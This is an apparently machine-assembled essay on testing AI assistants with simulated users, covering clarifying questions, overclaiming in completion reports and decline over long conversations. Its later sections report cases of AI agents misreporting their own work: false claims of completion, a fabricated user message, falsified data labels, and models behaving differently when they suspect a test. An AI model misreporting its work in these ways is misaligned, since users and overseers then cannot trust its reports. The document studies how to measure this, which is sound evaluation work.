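People also try to reach this point with as little joint effort as possible, an idea from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*. A speaker who can't think of a word may break off and let the listener supply it, because that takes the two of them less work than a perfectly planned sentence. Incomplete requests are therefore a normal part of cooperation. The Berlin manager reasonably leaves out the time zone, since she has no reason to think it matters and can expect a competent helper to ask if it does.

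Asking a question is more burdensome in some media than in others. Clark and Brennan list eleven "costs" of communication, including the effort of forming a sentence, waiting for a reply and changing speakers. Changing speakers is easy face to face but laborious in letters or email, so people try to do more in each message. It is also easy in a live chat. When a coding agent works for an hour while its user is in a meeting, the exchange is more like email, because a question from the agent may hold up the work until she returns.

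### What a question is worth

An assistant should ask when guessing would cost more, on average, than the question. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely reading of the request, *L* the time lost if that reading is wrong, and *c* the time it takes to ask and answer. The assistant should then ask if:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. A wrong guess wastes ten minutes, and a question takes one minute. Guessing the more likely reading wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, so asking saves three minutes.

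Now suppose a simulated user gives enough detail in its opening message to make one reading 98 percent likely. Guessing wastes only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 minutes on average, while asking still takes one minute, so the assistant should start work without asking. Good conduct here depends on how the simulated user writes, and an assistant that never asks anything in this test has done nothing wrong.

The table shows the average cost in minutes of three ways of behaving.

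| Assistant | Vague user | Front-loading user |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Always asks | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asks only when the request is vague | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If more than about 79 percent of the simulated users give the details in their first message, an assistant that never asks wastes less of their time on average than one that always asks. A developer who chose between the two by that average would pick the assistant that wastes more of a vague user's time. Training with such simulated users would also teach an assistant not to ask. This matters in practice because, as Gul and colleagues found, prompted simulators reveal more in their first message than real users do.

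An assistant should sometimes ask a question even when it is fairly sure what the user wants. If asking takes one minute, an assistant that is 98 percent sure should still ask when a wrong guess would take more than 50 minutes to fix, as deleting the wrong files might.

An assistant can also reduce the time lost to wrong guesses without asking. It might look up the missing fact, or state its assumption clearly so that the user can catch a mistake early. If the manager reads "I have assumed Berlin time" and can correct a wrong guess in two minutes instead of ten, guessing loses 0.8 minutes on average and is slightly better than asking.

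### How often assistants ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label what each message did in three conversation datasets. People talked to language models in WildChat and a set from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In MultiWOZ, people played both the customer and the assistant.

Language models clarified in 2 percent of their turns, and the people talking to them did so in 6 percent. The reported finding that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification therefore compares assistants with users. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns, so the figures don't show that language models ask less than people in the same role.

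Users corrected the assistant or rephrased their request in about 23 percent of turns with language models, compared with 7 percent with human assistants. Human assistants therefore seem to have managed with equally few questions, perhaps because their tasks were easier to understand. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the differences in tasks make direct comparison difficult. Language models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. A long answer can cover several interpretations of a request, but the user then has to read it all.

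Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the opening message alone, how the user would continue. If the model predicted that the user would have to correct or clarify something, the assistant was supposed to ask a clarifying question in its first reply. If the model predicted that the user would build on the answer, the assistant was supposed to ask a follow-up question. For the remaining messages, the assistant was supposed to ask neither kind of question.

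Seven models, the newest from early 2025, were right 23 percent of the time on average, while choosing at random would give 33 percent. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and 2 percent of the time when one was. These figures imply that about 22 percent of the tasks needed no question, so a program that never asked anything would have scored about 22 percent, almost as high as the models.

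However, the other tasks probably did not all call for a question. One message labeled as needing clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?" A list of common causes would be a useful answer, and the user could then add details. The labels reflect how people continued after replies from OpenAI's earlier models, not whether a question would have saved them time.

Agents also ask few clarifying questions in real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. It counts a user's prompt and everything the agent does in response as one turn, and its figures on questions and pushback cover only Claude Code. In the April 2026 release, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 1.4 percent of turns, while developers interrupted it in about 5 percent and otherwise pushed back in 39 percent.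 In the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, it asked in about 3 percent of turns and developers pushed back in about 46 percent.

The contrast between these rates doesn't show how often the agent should have asked a question, because the denominator includes every turn, even those in which the user gave a clear order. A question also wouldn't have prevented every objection. In one session, a developer asked the agent to update a README file, and it started running installation commands instead. In another, the agent overlooked a data field that it could have found by itself. A third developer first wanted to hide a command and later decided to remove it, which she might not have known when the session began. Some of the objections probably do reflect missing questions, since Tang and colleagues found that misread intent is common in coding sessions.

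Counting questions also misses other ways of checking with the user. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes any files. In the September data, the step that ends planning made up 0.1 percent of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. Developers evidently treat the plan as a chance to redirect the agent, much as they would a question.

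Whether questions outnumber interruptions depends on the data. Anthropic found that on complex tasks its agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite across all tasks. Their developers were early adopters of a new logging tool who worked on public projects, so they may not be typical either.

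### Missing questions and needless ones

A better test counts both kinds of error. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each of 500 detailed reports of problems in real software. An agent received either the full report or the vague one, and could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, that had the full report. Asking about a full report counted as needless, and not asking about a vague one counted as a miss.

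Most models rarely asked clarifying questions unless their instructions encouraged it. The table shows the results when the instructions described questions as critical to success. The last two columns are illustrative and use the times from the worked example, where a needless question wastes one minute and a missed question wastes the three minutes that asking would have saved.

| Model | Needless questions (%) | Missed questions (%) | Minutes lost per 100 reports, half of them vague | Minutes lost per 100 reports, a tenth of them vague |
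|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 18 | 29 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36 | 10 | 33 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 6 | 56 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6 | 66 | 102 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 4 | 94 | 143 | 32 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 150 | 30 |

Claude Sonnet 4 does best in both cases. But when vague reports are rare, Claude Sonnet 3.5 drops from second place to fifth, behind Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked anything. A tester therefore can't rank these assistants without knowing how often their users leave out something important. Ambig-SWE can't be used to estimate this, because the researchers chose its mix of reports.

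The instructions also strongly affected how often models failed to ask. When they only mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81 percent of the necessary questions instead of 10 percent. DeepSeek-v2, by contrast, missed more questions the more strongly the instructions encouraged it to ask. A result from one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of an assistant's behavior under another.

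In a separate experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask clarifying questions. All six solved more of the vague reports than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 percent. Asking more questions did not necessarily help. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per report and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but the two obtained about the same amount of information and had similar success rates. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 asked immediately, often about technical details that the person reporting the problem might not know.

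Some of the "missed" questions may not have been necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 could sometimes make up for a vague report by exploring the code and trying several solutions. Agents may also have remembered the fixes from their training data, since the software is public. But the vague reports contained fewer error messages and less code than naturally vague ones do, so they may make questions look more valuable than they usually are.

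### Whether talking helps

Another alternative to counting questions is to measure whether a longer conversation produces a better result. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) has pairs of language models play games in which each player has information the other needs. In one game, the first player sees a photograph and the second has to find it among six. A photograph is hard to describe completely in a few words, so the first player can't front-load all the information, and there is no need to control a simulated user to prevent it.

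Each player can use up to 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words, over the whole game. The researchers split this allowance across 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns should never hurt, because the players could spread the same message across them. The extra turns should help if the players use them to ask useful questions.

In most games, however, the results stayed flat or got worse. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 available turns on average. The models tended to settle on an answer without checking it, despite instructions not to finish until they were sure.

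In a game where players look for the one person who appears in both of their databases, results improved with more turns, but much of the improvement came from guessing. A simple program that proposed random entries did better over 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without such a baseline, a tester can't tell whether higher success in a longer conversation came from good questions.

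In an earlier version of the photograph game, people found the right picture 86 to 91 percent of the time and used about 60 words in total. They did better than the models despite having more pictures to choose from, but they spoke aloud and had no word limit, so the comparison is rough.

These games are good evidence that the models were poor at drawing out information. They are weaker evidence of how an assistant treats its user, because the other player is a model that shares the goal, answers every question and has no competing tasks.

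### Costs that patient users hide

Most simulated users are patient. If a simulated user answers every question fully and never objects, needless questions lower the assistant's score little or not at all. The assistant can then raise its score by asking about everything, including facts it already has.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to prevent this by putting a price on conversation. Because judging each reply on its own favours an immediate answer, CollabLLM's training continues the conversation with a simulated user after each possible reply and averages the results:

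reward for a reply = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

An LLM judge scores engagement, and the length penalty rises with the number of tokens up to a maximum of 1. In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model assumed the user wanted lower-case text with common words such as "the" removed, while CollabLLM asked about the user's preferences. A judge that saw only the reply rated the guess higher. Scores based on simulated continuations of the conversation were higher for the question, because it led to the right program.

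The researchers also tested the ordinary model with instructions to ask clarifying questions. With simulated users, it did better on all three kinds of task than it did without the instructions, and it wrote 5 to 15 percent fewer tokens per conversation.

In the study with people, participants who used CollabLLM needed 10.4 percent less time than those who used the ordinary model, and 15.6 percent less than those who used the model with instructions to ask. This implies that the instructions made people about 6 percent slower. The simulations had not shown this slowdown, because their efficiency score counted the assistant's words and not the time a person spends reading a question, thinking about it and answering it.

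A difference of 6 percent could be due to chance, and participants had to continue for at least eight turns even if they got what they wanted sooner. Not everyone disliked the questions, either. Ratings of the model with instructions rose during the conversation, while ratings of the ordinary model fell between the sixth and ninth turns.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent, so training with simulated users can produce an assistant that people like better. But it still asked needless questions, and one participant complained that it had asked for information they had already given. In a separate test using questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the ordinary model. It also did so on 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 10 percent. With the time estimates used earlier, this change would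 save time only if more than about 14 percent of users' questions were ambiguous.

### Simulated users that make questions count

To test clarification properly, a tester has to control what the simulated user discloses. The tester can withhold a fact, such as the time zone, and have the simulated user reveal it only when the assistant asks for it. A vague request for "any other details" shouldn't release everything at once. Each scenario also needs a version whose opening message includes the fact, so that an assistant can't do well by always asking or never asking. SWE-Interact and UserSWE already control disclosure in similar ways, but a test also has to match how often real users leave things out. If the tester doesn't know how often that happens, it is safer to report results for several rates of omission.

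The tester should also charge for questions. A suitable score is the total time the user loses:

cost to the user = time spent answering questions + time lost to wrong guesses

Token counts are a crude measure of this time. "Which time zone do you use?" and "What did your accountant decide about deposits?" are about equally long, but the manager can answer the first from memory and may have to make a phone call to answer the second. Testers could time real people as they answer a sample of the assistant's questions and set the penalty for each question accordingly. They could also have the simulated user become brusque or leave when the assistant repeats a question. But if the penalty for asking is too high, it will reward assistants for not asking. In the worked example, an assistant facing a five-minute penalty for asking should guess, because the penalty for guessing is only four.

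Finally, some simulated users should not know the answer. If the user knows it with probability *k*, and the assistant has to guess when she doesn't, it should ask only if:

*k* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If an answer would save four minutes and asking takes one, asking is worthwhile only if the user has more than a 25 percent chance of knowing the answer. Ambig-SWE partly accounts for users who don't know, since its simulated user replies that it doesn't have the information when the report doesn't contain it. But when agents had to ask questions, the simulated user was also told which files needed changing, which many people who report a problem wouldn't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

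Users may also not have decided what they want, which Eisenstein and colleagues give as one reason people are hard to simulate. A simulated user with a complete hidden goal has an answer ready for every question about it, so a test with such users favours asking over showing a draft. The Berlin manager may have no opinion on whether the export should include each course's end date until she sees a spreadsheet without it. A simulated manager could behave the same way if the tester let her form that preference only after seeing the draft.

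## Overclaiming: reports the user cannot easily check

Users rely on an assistant's report of what it has done to decide whether to close the session, send out a spreadsheet or ask for another attempt. A false report of success can look exactly like a true one until someone checks the work.

### Claims and the evidence behind them

Overclaiming depends on the evidence the assistant had when it wrote the report, so even a true report can be an overclaim. The Berlin assistant's report would have been an overclaim even if its last edit had worked.

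| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports it | Accurate report | Honest error |
| The evidence does not support it | Overclaiming that happens to be right | Overclaiming that misleads the user |

It can be hard to tell overclaiming from honest error. Suppose the assistant finds the export code and makes it add one hour to every time, which turns 23:00 UTC back into midnight in Berlin. It compares every exported date with the system, finds that they match and reports that it has fixed the bug. But all the courses on the list take place in winter. In summer Berlin is two hours ahead of UTC, so the July dates will still come out a day early. The check supports a claim about the listed dates, but not the claim that the bug is fixed. This is probably overclaiming, because language models have information about summer time and the assistant could have written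 that it had checked only winter dates.

Fabricated facts are usually about the world, such as a function that a software library doesn't contain, but they can also appear in an assistant's account of its own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards), includes an example. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. The message was fabricated and the new count was a false report on the task, so a tester should record both.

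An assistant lies only if it knows that a claim is false and intends to mislead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a difficult case in April 2026. He had an AI set up some new computers with a script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported only that the task was done. When he asked later, the AI could tell him that the script had failed. The report was an overclaim because the errors were already in the session. The transcript can't show whether it was also a lie, because that depends on what the model was representing internally when it wrote the report. A tester can count the overclaim without settling that question.

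### False reports in real coding sessions

The study by Tang and colleagues provides the best evidence on false reports in everyday use. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. Most are chats that developers saved and published with the tool SpecStory, and the rest come from SWE-chat.

GPT-5.4 read each whole session, because an objection in turn 8 may only make sense given a request in turn 3. For each breakdown that the developer had objected to, it wrote a record with quotations. It then checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records.

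Two experts read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93 percent to be genuine breakdowns. In another 30 sessions, annotators gave the program an average of 1.77 out of 2 for how completely it had found the visible breakdowns. GPT-5.4 labelled the form each breakdown took. In a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' final ones 84 percent of the time, while the two experts had agreed 79 percent of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the whole procedure on 500 sessions, and it found 362 breakdowns, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4.

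The table gives the percentage of breakdowns that took each form. The columns add up to more than 100 because about 30 percent of the breakdowns had more than one label.

| What the agent did | All | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
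| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

In one case of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and verified. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it. In 28 percent of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it visibly had not.

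The 22.6 percent is a share of recorded breakdowns, not of sessions or completion reports. It also doesn't exactly match the definition of overclaiming, because GPT-5.4 compared the agent's claim with what later came to light, not with the evidence the agent had at the time. If the agent in the database case had run suitable checks and they had passed, its report was an honest error. In nearly half of the misreporting cases, the logs didn't show why the agent had made the false report.

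Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent per user message, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. False reports could still have become less common. For example, if breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share of misreporting rose from 20 to 25 percent, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred. The share may also have grown partly because command-line sessions, which have more misreporting, became more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share rose in both, but by amounts that chance could explain.

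These figures omit false reports that no developer caught, and that omission could reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose one agent makes ten false reports that are easy to check and its users catch half of them, while another makes thirty that are hard to check and its users catch a tenth. The study would record five for the first agent and three for the second, so the worse agent would look better. The finding that 90.5 percent of breakdowns led only to extra effort or lost trust for developers is also not very reassuring, because it covers only the problems that somebody caught.

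The checking step also removes some possible false reports. GPT-5.4 rejected about 4,900 records that claimed the agent hadn't done something, because the agent might have done it outside the visible log. Not all of these records were about false reports, but they outnumber the roughly 3,600 cases of misreporting that the study kept. Rejecting them was sensible because the log couldn't prove the claim, but it means that a chat log alone is often not enough to tell whether an agent did what it reported.

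### Overselling on difficult work

Greenblatt describes overclaiming in the kind of work where users are least likely to notice it. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large tasks that ran for a long time without supervision and had no simple test of success. He found that the models often skipped the harder parts and then wrote a long list of what they had done, sometimes with check marks, that implied the task was complete. They almost never wrote that they were unsure whether they had done a good job.

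In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on one job while it waits for another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it answered that it had not.

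He also had a second copy of the model review the work. This helped in simple cases, but the first model's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work was finished, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Some runs that cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better in review. An LLM judge that reads the assistant's report could make the same mistake, and a tester who used it to compare assistants would then favour the one that oversells its work.

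A model may be unable to judge its own work, but a confident report is still an overclaim, because the model then has no evidence that the work is good. The cause matters to a developer who wants to correct the behaviour. If the model can't see that the conversion is incomplete, it isn't hiding anything, and the remedy is a more capable model rather than a more honest one. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell whether a model is hiding a flaw or failing to see it.

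The models' answers to direct questions suggest that inability isn't the whole explanation. If a model answers at once that it skipped part of the task, it could evidently have included this in its report. However, a question like "did you complete the full instructions?" may suggest that something is missing. Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and one model kept asking him where the problem was when there was none. A tester could check for this by asking the same question after sessions in which the assistant had finished everything. If it reports gaps there too, its admissions are weak evidence of what it could have reported earlier.

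His account describes only his own experience with unusually hard tasks and gives no counts. It is good evidence that overselling happens on such tasks, but it can't show how often it happens or whether newer models still do it. He estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

### What developers measure

Developers can count false reports without waiting for a user to complain, because they have the complete record of what the model did. Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find those where the model's final report contradicted its actions. In environments that all the compared models had trained in, it flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16 and 0.30 percent. Anthropic built the classifier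 to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

In a separate audit, investigator models ran about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigators could play the user and simulate the results of Mythos 5.1's tools. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. It scored about the same as other recent models on other measures of misleading users, such as leaving out important facts and not disclosing careless work. That is worrying because much of the overselling Greenblatt describes consists of leaving things out.

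The audit's scores are useful only for comparing models. The judge scores every session for false claims of completion, including sessions where the model had no task to complete, so the average depends heavily on which situations Anthropic chose. The investigator and the judge were also Claude models, so they might share some of the tested model's blind spots.

The coding-deception test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to measuring overclaiming. It counts final messages that misrepresent what the model did, what tools it had, what it verified or whether it is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as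 Astra.

These results suggest that newer models make fewer false reports, at least in these tests, but they can't be used to predict how many a user will see. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to produce dishonest reports and left out instructions that its products normally use to prevent them. Anthropic's rates come from the much broader mix of tasks it uses for training. Rates can vary greatly with the choice of test. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives Sonnet 4.6 a rate of 65.2 percent for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 4.6 percent for the newer Fable 5. In the training episodes, Sonnet 4.6's rate is 0.46 percent.

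### Models that suspect a test

A model might also report more honestly because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, though it may treat a session as a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by starting from 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence or success, in 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of these sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and under 1 percent in the original sessions.

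When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. The models' stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the difference in serious misbehaviour. But the serious flags were mainly for actions such as deleting data without permission, so this is only indirect evidence about false reports.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of sessions, depending on reasoning effort. In one test, which required models to label data for a study of AI welfare, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned it is, because the model so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

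A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. The model may be more careful because it expects someone to grade its report, or more careless because it thinks the task has no consequences. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the instructions did not mention one. Its low rate of false reports was also measured in training episodes, so the rate may not hold with a user who isn't grading the work.

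This threatens the assumption that results from any test with a simulated user carry over to real use. The classifier that Meshi and colleagues trained recognised simulated shoppers almost every time, and an assistant might use the same clues. Testers can compare sessions where the assistant shows signs of suspecting a test with sessions where it doesn't, as OpenAI did, but they also need to know how often the assistant makes false reports in real work.

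### When a false report earns a better rating

Even a perfectly realistic user would not reliably penalise overclaiming. Suppose two assistants each attempt 100 tasks, succeeding at 70 and failing at 30. One reports its failures honestly, and the other always reports success. Users give a 5 when they believe the task succeeded, a 2 when the assistant admits failure, and a 1 when they discover that a report of success was false.

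The honest assistant's average rating is:

(70 × 5 + 30 × 2) ÷ 100 = 4.10

If users expose 20 percent of the false reports, they discover 6 and believe the other 24. The overclaiming assistant then averages:

(70 × 5 + 24 × 5 + 6 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.76

The table shows how this average changes with the share of false reports that users expose.

| False reports exposed | Overclaiming assistant | Honest assistant |
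|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| 20% | 4.76 | 4.10 |
| 50% | 4.40 | 4.10 |
| 75% | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 100% | 3.80 | 4.10 |

Honesty earns the higher rating only if users expose more than 75 percent of the false reports. The threshold depends on the three ratings:

exposure needed = (believed success − admitted failure) ÷ (believed success − exposed false report) = (5 − 2) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75

The number of failed tasks doesn't affect this threshold. If users valued honesty more and gave an admitted failure a 3, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Either way, a discovery counts only if it happens before the user gives the rating.

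Overclaiming can hide a large difference in ability. An honest assistant that fails only 10 of 100 tasks gets an average rating of 4.70, which is lower than the 4.76 of the overclaiming assistant that fails 30. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings would reward false reports more than better work.

Users who catch a false report may also trust the assistant less and rate its later work lower. With 20 percent exposure, the overclaiming assistant collects 66 more rating points over the 100 tasks than the equally capable honest one. The two would be equal only if each of the 6 discoveries reduced the overclaiming assistant's later ratings by another 11 points in total. A loss that large could happen if the user stopped using the assistant altogether, but a test that scores each session separately would not measure it.

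In a simulation, the tester chooses what the user can see, which determines, often unintentionally, what share of overclaims the user catches. A simulated user that sees only the assistant's messages catches almost no overclaims, while one that reads every command and its output may catch nearly all of them. The ratings can therefore favour either an assistant that overclaims or one that reports accurately.

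### What a test of overclaiming needs

The tester has to establish what happened using evidence from outside the conversation. Sometimes the record of the assistant's actions is enough. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. It reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but a program could check such a claim by counting the files the agent opened. To check whether the Berlin dates are right, the tester also has to run the export and compare the dates with the system.

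Testers can also set tasks that the assistant can't complete, so that any report of success is false. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks, including a request to change code that didn't exist. Testers should mix such tasks with ordinary ones, or an assistant could score well by reporting failure every time.

Next, the tester has to split the final report into claims and compare each with the facts and with the evidence the assistant had. The Berlin report contains at least three claims: the export runs, the bug is fixed and all dates are correct. The first is true and supported by the evidence, and the other two are neither. A language model can extract the claims, but it should judge them from the raw output, not the assistant's commentary, since write-ups misled some of Greenblatt's reviewers. Comparing claims will not catch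 omissions, so the tester also needs a list of what the user should have learned, such as that a script printed errors.

The score should also count how often the assistant clearly reports success when it has good evidence. Otherwise an assistant that adds "I can't be certain this works" to every message would get a perfect score, even though its reports would be useless to the manager.

Finally, the simulated user needs a way to inspect the work instead of approving whatever it receives. The simulated manager should be able to open the spreadsheet, compare a few dates and ask what the assistant checked. Nobody knows what share of false reports real users catch, because complaint logs contain only the ones they caught. Researchers could estimate this share by checking every completion claim in a sample of real sessions and counting how many of the false ones the user had challenged. Until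 they do, testers should vary how often the simulated user inspects the work and give the results for each rate.

A simulated user who inspects the work can also test how the assistant responds when someone questions its report. Greenblatt's models usually admitted the gap as soon as he asked. In Apollo's data-labelling test, Astra sometimes repeated its false claim to a person or withheld a correction. A manager who asks "did you compare the dates?" would get the truth from an assistant that admits gaps when asked, but if the assistant might repeat a false claim, she would have to check the spreadsheet herself.

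## What changes when the interaction is long

Tests of single exchanges, however many, would miss problems that develop over a long session. Later work builds on earlier work, so if the assistant guesses the Berlin firm's time zone wrongly in its third message, it may use the same guess in the reminder emails and the weekly report, and the manager then has three things to correct instead of one. Requirements also change, so the assistant has to keep track of which ones still apply. It works from the text of the conversation, and early instructions may affect its responses less as that text grows. The user also gets tired and may accept a poor result or leave.

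### One request in several pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same tasks given either all at once or bit by bit. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The first piece states the goal, and each of the others adds a detail. For example, a maths problem about a boy making snowballs starts with the question of how long he will take. Later messages add how many he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

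GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever best fit the conversation. The session ended when the assistant answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version that the assistant received credit for its best answer at any turn. It therefore had several attempts, while a model given the complete instruction had one.

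Fifteen models, none newer than early 2025, did six kinds of task and attempted each instruction ten times. Their scores fell by an average of 39 percent when instructions were split. The paper's introduction describes this as a drop from 90 to 65 percent, but the drop is larger in the detailed results. The models averaged 84 percent with complete instructions and 49 percent with split ones on the four tasks that had right and wrong answers.

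To find out why, the researchers varied how the information arrived. The table gives average scores in percent on those four tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

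Rewording the instruction as a list of pieces lowered the score by only about two points, so information lost in the rewording can't explain the drop. In the last row, GPT-4o had every piece in a single message by the end of the conversation, yet it scored 14 points lower than when it received that list at the start. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, rather than from incomplete information.

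Whether an instruction was split mattered more than how many turns it was split across. When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, both GPT-4o models did much worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, and further splitting made little difference. In a translation task, where each turn added two sentences to a document, neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A model can translate each sentence as it arrives, whereas a new condition in a maths problem may change the whole answer. The translation score was poor at detecting errors that span sentences, so it may have missed some decline in quality.

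The main difficulty was therefore revising an answer given too early. The models tended to propose complete solutions before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those solutions. Proposing a solution too early is often a clarification failure, and continuing to rely on it is stubbornness if the model keeps an assumption that a later message contradicts.

### Lower ability or lower reliability

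Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts, using the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The researchers conclude that models mainly lose reliability rather than ability.

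However, this division is less informative than it seems on tasks with right and wrong answers, where each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100, so the whole drop from 100 to 60 percent success counts as unreliability. The result does mean that the models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, which is why the researchers advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong.

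With the randomness setting at zero for both the assistant and the simulated user, the gap between the best and worst runs was still about 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 points with complete instructions. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, so a tester who runs each scenario once learns little about how an assistant usually handles it.

### Models of 2026

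Newer models still have the problem, though it is smaller on some tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

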